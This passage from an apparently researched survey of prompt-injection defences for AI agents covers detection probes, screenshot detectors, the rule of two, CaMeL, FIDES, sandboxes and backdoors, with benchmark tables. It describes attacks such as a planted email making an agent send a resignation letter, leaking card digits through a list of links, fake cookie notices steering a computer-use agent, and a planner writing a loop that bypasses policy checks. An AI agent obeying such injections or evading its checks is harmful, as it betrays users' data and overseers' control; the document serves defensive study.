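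Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with three kinds of harmless cases from the same point in the same task. The first was the tool result without the injection. The second kept the injection's formatting but contained a harmless notice. The third contained an instruction for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting. They trained new probes with the first two kinds as harmless examples. The table shows the median share of cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5. "Familiar" applications appeared in the probe's training and "new" ones did not.

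| Test case | Standard probe, familiar | New probe, familiar | Standard probe, new | New probe, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Same tool result without the attack | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice with the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The new probes raised far fewer false alarms but missed many plain-text attacks in new applications. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, the new probes caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82% of those in new ones. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test the probes against attackers who know about them, and they cite earlier work in which such attackers optimised inputs to make a model's internal activity look harmless.

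Detecting an injection also doesn't show how to stop the model from obeying it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Readable Before Actionable* that a probe can distinguish instructions from data without identifying a change to the model's internal state that would alter its next action. They did find changes that reduced attack success, but these transferred poorly between the input channels they tested.

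Anthropic runs probes on tool results in many of its products. Its July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 and other models used the automated attacker Shade, with 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the success rate per attempt with reasoning on, then the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded (out of 40 for coding and 14 for computer use).

| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes |
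| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.41% (11) | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) |

In coding, probes reduced successful attempts by about 70% for three of the four models. In computer use, they reduced them by 28% to 54% and hardly changed the number of vulnerable scenarios. Probes may work less well when the agent operates a graphical interface, but the computer-use attacker also had the advantage of optimising directly against the test cases. Against the stronger coding attacker that Anthropic used in September, probes greatly reduced the success rate but left most scenarios vulnerable.

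In the July browser test, Anthropic combined probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, and no attack succeeded against the other three models. An attack has to get past both layers, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

### Detecting injections in screenshots

A text filter can't examine a planted review in a screenshot unless other software first extracts the words, and even then it may not recognise them as an attack. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran five text-based detectors on text extracted from screenshots. The best, PromptArmor, uses a language model to find injected instructions and caught 29% of attacks on average, while DataSentinel caught 2%.

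SnapGuard combines two checks that need no large model. The first measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot. If *g* is the change in brightness at each pixel, the measure is the variance of its size:

φ = mean(*g*²) − (mean(*g*))².

Ordinary pages have a high value because they mix text, photos and buttons. Du and colleagues found that many malicious screenshots were unusually smooth, and SnapGuard flags any screenshot with a value below 4,450. Two ordinary examples had values of about 17,000, and two malicious ones had values of 457 and 2,672.

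SnapGuard's second check extracts text from the screenshot, then inverts the nearly white areas and extracts text again, which can reveal pale writing on a white background. It searches both results for phrases typical of attacks, such as requests for passwords or invitations to click a link.

The table compares detection rates for some of the attacks described earlier. PromptArmor received extracted text, while GPT-4o and SnapGuard received the image.

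| Attack | PromptArmor | GPT-4o, asked to find injections | SnapGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pop-ups | 0% | 84% | 70% |
| WASP's posts and comments | 38% | 92% | 71% |
| VPI-Bench, computer use | 78% | 93% | 81% |
| WebInject's altered pixels | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Altered product photo on its own | 0% | 4% | 75% |
| Altered product photo within a screenshot | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| False alarms on ordinary screenshots | 0% | 0% | 14% |

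GPT-4o recognised most readable injections but almost no adversarial images, which contain no instruction to read. It took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard. SnapGuard did better on adversarial images but missed most altered photos that were only part of a page, perhaps because one photo barely changes the variance of the whole screenshot. An attacker who knew about SnapGuard's smoothness check could probably defeat it by adding a patterned background, and a harmless, plain login page might trigger it.

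Commercial detectors may do better. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5's browser defences include classifiers that look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of an interface. Anthropic's test attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. It succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These rates don't show how well the classifiers detect manipulated images.

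### Jailbreaks and backdoors

Jailbreak filters usually look for harmful content, so they miss most injections for the same reason refusal training does. Many of the injections that got past the filters in the 12-defence study contained nothing obviously harmful. One claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting.

Most injection defences would be of little use against jailbreaks. Spotlighting marks untrusted tool results, but a jailbreak arrives in the user's own message. MELON and AgentSentry look for actions that don't depend on the user's request, but a jailbroken model does what its user asked. A classifier can cover both attacks if its developer trains it on both, as Meta did with PromptGuard. It then has the weaknesses of such classifiers against each attack.

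Backdoors are even harder for a text filter to catch. The trigger might be a hotel chain's name, and a filter that deleted every possible trigger would also delete legitimate mentions of hotels. Re-running the agent is more promising in principle, because it tests what the text causes the agent to do. If the chain's name made the agent send an email even when its only task was to summarise pages, MELON would flag the call. It would probably miss a backdoor that only made the agent prefer that chain when the user asked for a hotel, because the summarising run wouldn't include a booking. AgentSentry would have trouble with either backdoor, because it deletes only passages that the model identifies as attempts to direct it, and nothing about a name would lead a backdoored model to identify it as one.

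## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training, filters and detectors make injections less likely to succeed, but none of them stops every attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". In one of OpenAI's tests, a planted email instructed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter.

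A developer who expects some injections to succeed can limit the agent's actions afterwards. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model recognising the attack. Ordinary logins don't control an agent's actions precisely enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential lets an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

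### The rule of two

The hotel agent can leak a booking confirmation because it reads pages that strangers can write on, has access to private email and can send messages. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

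- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The last property is broader than Willison's, since it also covers actions such as deleting a folder. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

In Meta's examples, a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details must ask before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. A research assistant may browse freely and fill in forms, but only in a browser with no saved logins. A coding agent may change a company's systems without asking, but it reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also change its permissions partway through a task. For example, it might research on the open web and then permanently lose its outside connection before opening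 internal files.

The hotel comparison easily satisfies the rule because the agent doesn't need the mailbox to compare prices. The rule is much harder to apply to an assistant that answers email in the background, because it needs all three properties for most of its work. Meta concedes that human approval is disruptive in such cases. The rule also doesn't stop a planted review from getting the agent to recommend a bad hotel, because a misleading answer doesn't require private data or an outside connection.

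### CaMeL on a small email task

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted content. The privileged model never reads that content or the quarantined model's output, but it can pass the output to a tool using a variable name that stands for it.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a gap in this design. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't change the plan, but can get the quarantined model to return a different address, so the agent sends the document to the wrong person.

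CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, closes this gap by tracking where every value came from. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python: fetch the last email, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, send the reminder there.
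2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which allows only trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address as a known contact, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

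Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the latest booking confirmation. The planning model never receives that instruction, and no line of the program forwards anything. If the injection instead replaces Bob's address with the attacker's, the check in step 5 stops the message or refers it to the user.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between steps 1 and 2. It works out the paths that the program could take and tests them against rules about the whole task, for example that an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and revises the program. CaMeL alone would discover the problem only when it reached the forbidden step, after carrying out the earlier ones. The check has to allow for a loop repeating any number of times, so it sometimes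 rejects a safe program.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, reprint CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo for two planning models.

| AgentDojo setting | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, o4-mini | Successful attacks, both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% | 1 of 288 |
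| Office work | 53.8% | 81.4% | 0 of 1,148 |
| Workplace chat | 48.6% | 68.6% | 0 of 210 |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% | 0 of 280 |

Only one attack in 1,926 succeeded. Completion rates depend heavily on the planning model, most of all for the travel tasks. Odersky and colleagues' own system completed 64.3% of those tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model can do most of them.

These figures don't show how much of the drop in completed tasks comes from the policy checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with the checks on and off. With the checks off, it completed 66.7% of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5. With them on, it completed 37.5% using either model. The sample is small, but a separate test on workplace chat also found a low completion rate with the checks on, 7 of 21 tasks.

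The policies added little measured security in return. Of the attacks that ran to completion, 5 of 622 succeeded with the policies off and none succeeded with them on, so separating the planner from the data stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two thirds of the banking cases, the attack needs a tool call that no sensible program for the user's task would contain.

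This probably makes the policies look less useful than they are. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and most try to trigger an unrelated action. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would instead try to manipulate the values, as in the example with Bob's address, and only the policy check protects against that.

Garby and colleagues built a system that recovers most of the lost tasks by letting a program mark an untrusted value as acceptable. It completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks when there was no attack. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both when the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data comes from can't distinguish a false bill from a real one in the same file.

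They also found errors in CaMeL's tracking. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the value can lose its tag. A program can also leak a secret through a line that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker stays the same and never gets a "secret" tag, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. Both faults are in CaMeL's implementation, not its design, so they are easier to fix than a model's susceptibility to persuasion.

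### FIDES and planning one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES. The planning model in FIDES chooses one action at a time, like an ordinary agent, and doesn't need a complete program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it under a variable name and shows the model only the name.

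Every piece of data has a label recording whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev another, the readers of a summary of both are

{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

One policy lets the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced that action. Another lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can combine or relax these policies for each tool.

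FIDES can also let the planning model see a small amount of untrusted information. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planning model uses this answer to decide whether to continue. If it does, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. An attacker could still cause an unwanted calendar entry, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward a booking confirmation.

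On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after checking by hand. The table shows the tasks completed when there was no attack. Its last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent has to read a tool's result to know what to do next. This test did not include the yes-or-no answers.

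| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Next step depends on a tool result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding the data lets the agent complete more tasks than using policies alone, except in travel, where the policies allow many of the tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text. FIDES lost the most in banking and chat, where the next step often depends on what the agent reads. A better model can recover some of the other losses. GPT-4o often made mistakes with variables, and replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

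### Sandboxes, links and checks on tool calls

Simpler limits don't require a new kind of planner. Meta's research assistant runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. OpenAI recommends that people use Atlas logged out of their accounts when the task allows it. A logged-out agent could compare hotels but not change a booking. When a task needs the account, a sandbox that allows the task also allows an attack that uses the same access.

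Developers also have to control which web addresses an agent opens, because an address can carry private data to the attacker's site, as in the image attacks described earlier. Meta suggests allowing only addresses from trusted sources and refusing any the agent composed itself.

A looser rule that lets the agent open any link it has read would still leak data. An attacker could list 1,000 links, one for each possible value of a card number's last three digits, and get the agent to open the matching one. That reveals three digits, or log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits, and the attacker can repeat it for the other digits.

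A classifier on tool calls checks each action before the software executes it. In Anthropic's browser tests, such a classifier combined with probes on incoming data stopped nearly every attack. A call to delete a system folder is suspicious in almost any context, but forwarding a booking confirmation may be legitimate, so the classifier needs the user's request and the agent's reason for sending the email to judge it.

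If the model that judges the agent's actions reads the hotel page, it is exposed to the same injection. Xiang and colleagues make this criticism of AgentArmor, a defence in which the judging model reads raw tool results. They would show it only a structured record of the task and the proposed change to the plan, which would leave an attacker much less room to write something persuasive.

### Asking the user

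CaMeL, the rule of two and most commercial agents leave the hard cases to the user. Atlas, for instance, asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This works only if people read the requests. Willison worries that constant requests lead people to approve everything, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

In the *RedTeamCUA* tests of OpenAI's Operator, attacks succeeded about a quarter as often when a simulated user stopped harmful actions as when the user approved everything. The reduction may be smaller for subtle attacks, because even a careful user might approve sharing a booking confirmation if the agent explains that the hotel needs it to show current prices.

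People should take approval requests more seriously when they get fewer of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* uses labels like those in FIDES to decide when a person must approve an action. It also gives the agent the policies in advance, so the agent can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. Agents with such labels needed less human approval than agents without them when both completed the same share of tasks.

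### Wrong values and unplanned steps

An attacker who can't add an action to an agent's plan may still be able to corrupt one already in it. CaMeL's policy for bank transfers in AgentDojo requires the recipient, but not the amount, to come from the user. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop. The agent looks up the price online, an injected page inflates it, and the policy allows the payment because Joe is the right recipient.

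A stricter policy also blocks some actions the user wants. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the recipient should come from the email, but the policy would block the payment.

Other tasks, such as finding a bug, can't follow a fixed plan because each step depends on what the agent has just read. A program can include branches for a few expected problems, but nobody can anticipate every problem, and an attacker may be able to choose which branch runs.

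The planning model can also bypass the protection to finish the task. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, which could carry out whatever the file requested. With the policy checks off, injections in the file worked much as they would on an ordinary agent.

Researchers disagree about how to defend agents. Willison argues that a defence that relies on more AI can't be good enough, because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that get past a 99% effective filter. He favours designs with firm guarantees. Xiang and colleagues accept that a general-purpose agent can't have complete guarantees. They would let the agent revise its plan, have a tightly restricted model review each revision, and aim to make attacks harder to carry out.

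Both positions are reasonable for different agents. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. It proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A company whose agent only handles refunds loses little by adopting one of these designs, but a coding agent would be close to useless if it had to plan every step in advance.

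### Planning for a screen the model can't see

Limits on actions work the same way whether the injection arrives as text or in an image. If the agent has no access to email, an adversarial photo of a hotel room can't make it forward emails. But CaMeL is hard to apply to computer-use agents, because its planner must write its program before it sees any data, and these agents normally look at the screen before every click.

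Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to reconcile the two. Their planning model writes one long program with branches for what might be on the screen. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another model answers a question such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter picks the branch. The vision model can also supply the coordinates of a button. The planner receives none of these models' output.

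The programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each program goes unused in any one run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. They report that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is the share of 109 tasks, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection, that the protected version completed within five attempts. It completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt. The reported gain for the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B also comes from repeated attempts. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved about 22% of all tasks, compared with 24.4% unprotected.

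A version based on FIDES did about as well within five attempts, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent because it calls the planner again at every step. The version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

An attacker can't add an action to the program but can mislead the vision model about what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

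CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to agents that click on a screen. A policy can check who will receive an email, but a click at certain coordinates might close a notice, delete a file or buy something. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out and tried to verify the vision model's answers. Comparing these answers with the page's code exposed simple image advertisements, but not advertisements with their own code, which could imitate a cookie notice in their code as well as on screen. They also had a second model check the first one's answer. An adversarial image got past this check even when they made it so cautious that it raised many false alarms.

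The design still prevents many attacks. A fake cookie notice can't make the agent open a terminal unless the program already has a step for that. Attacks also get harder as the attacker has to falsify more of what the vision model reports, so redirecting a bank transfer would be much more difficult than getting the agent to click on an advertisement once.

### Backdoors and jailbreaks

CaMeL and FIDES both depend on a trustworthy planning model. Costa and colleagues treat the model as a trusted part of the system, and Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker can't modify the planner. A backdoor planted in the model during training breaks this assumption.

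How much a backdoor matters depends on where its trigger appears. If the trigger is a hotel chain's name in search results, it never reaches CaMeL's planner. It reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a wrong value. If the user types the name in the request, it reaches the planner, which could add a line to the program that forwards an email to the attacker.

The policy check might not stop that line. CaMeLoT, for example, treats any text that the planner writes directly into the program as trusted, which would include the attacker's address. A rule that allowed only addresses from the user's contacts would work better.

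Odersky and colleagues designed their system assuming that the model might be malicious. The agent writes programs in Scala, and sensitive data arrives in a sealed container. A program may transform the contents, for example by summarising them with a trusted local model, but the compiler rejects any program that would print them or send them out. The user can read the summary, which the agent sees only as a row of asterisks. A backdoored model therefore can't leak the sealed data, though it can still misuse its permissions.

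Researchers can test such limits without a working backdoor. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool calls directly into AgentDojo runs, as if the model were already compromised, and then checked whether the surrounding software blocked them. This is a better test for backdoors than a list of injections, because weak limits can look strong when the model itself resists the injections.

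Limits on actions do little against most jailbreaks, because the user wants only the model's answer and there is no tool call to block. If the user wants the agent to attack someone else's computer, a sandbox without an internet connection would prevent it. Requiring approval would not, because the user who requested the attack would also be the one approving it.
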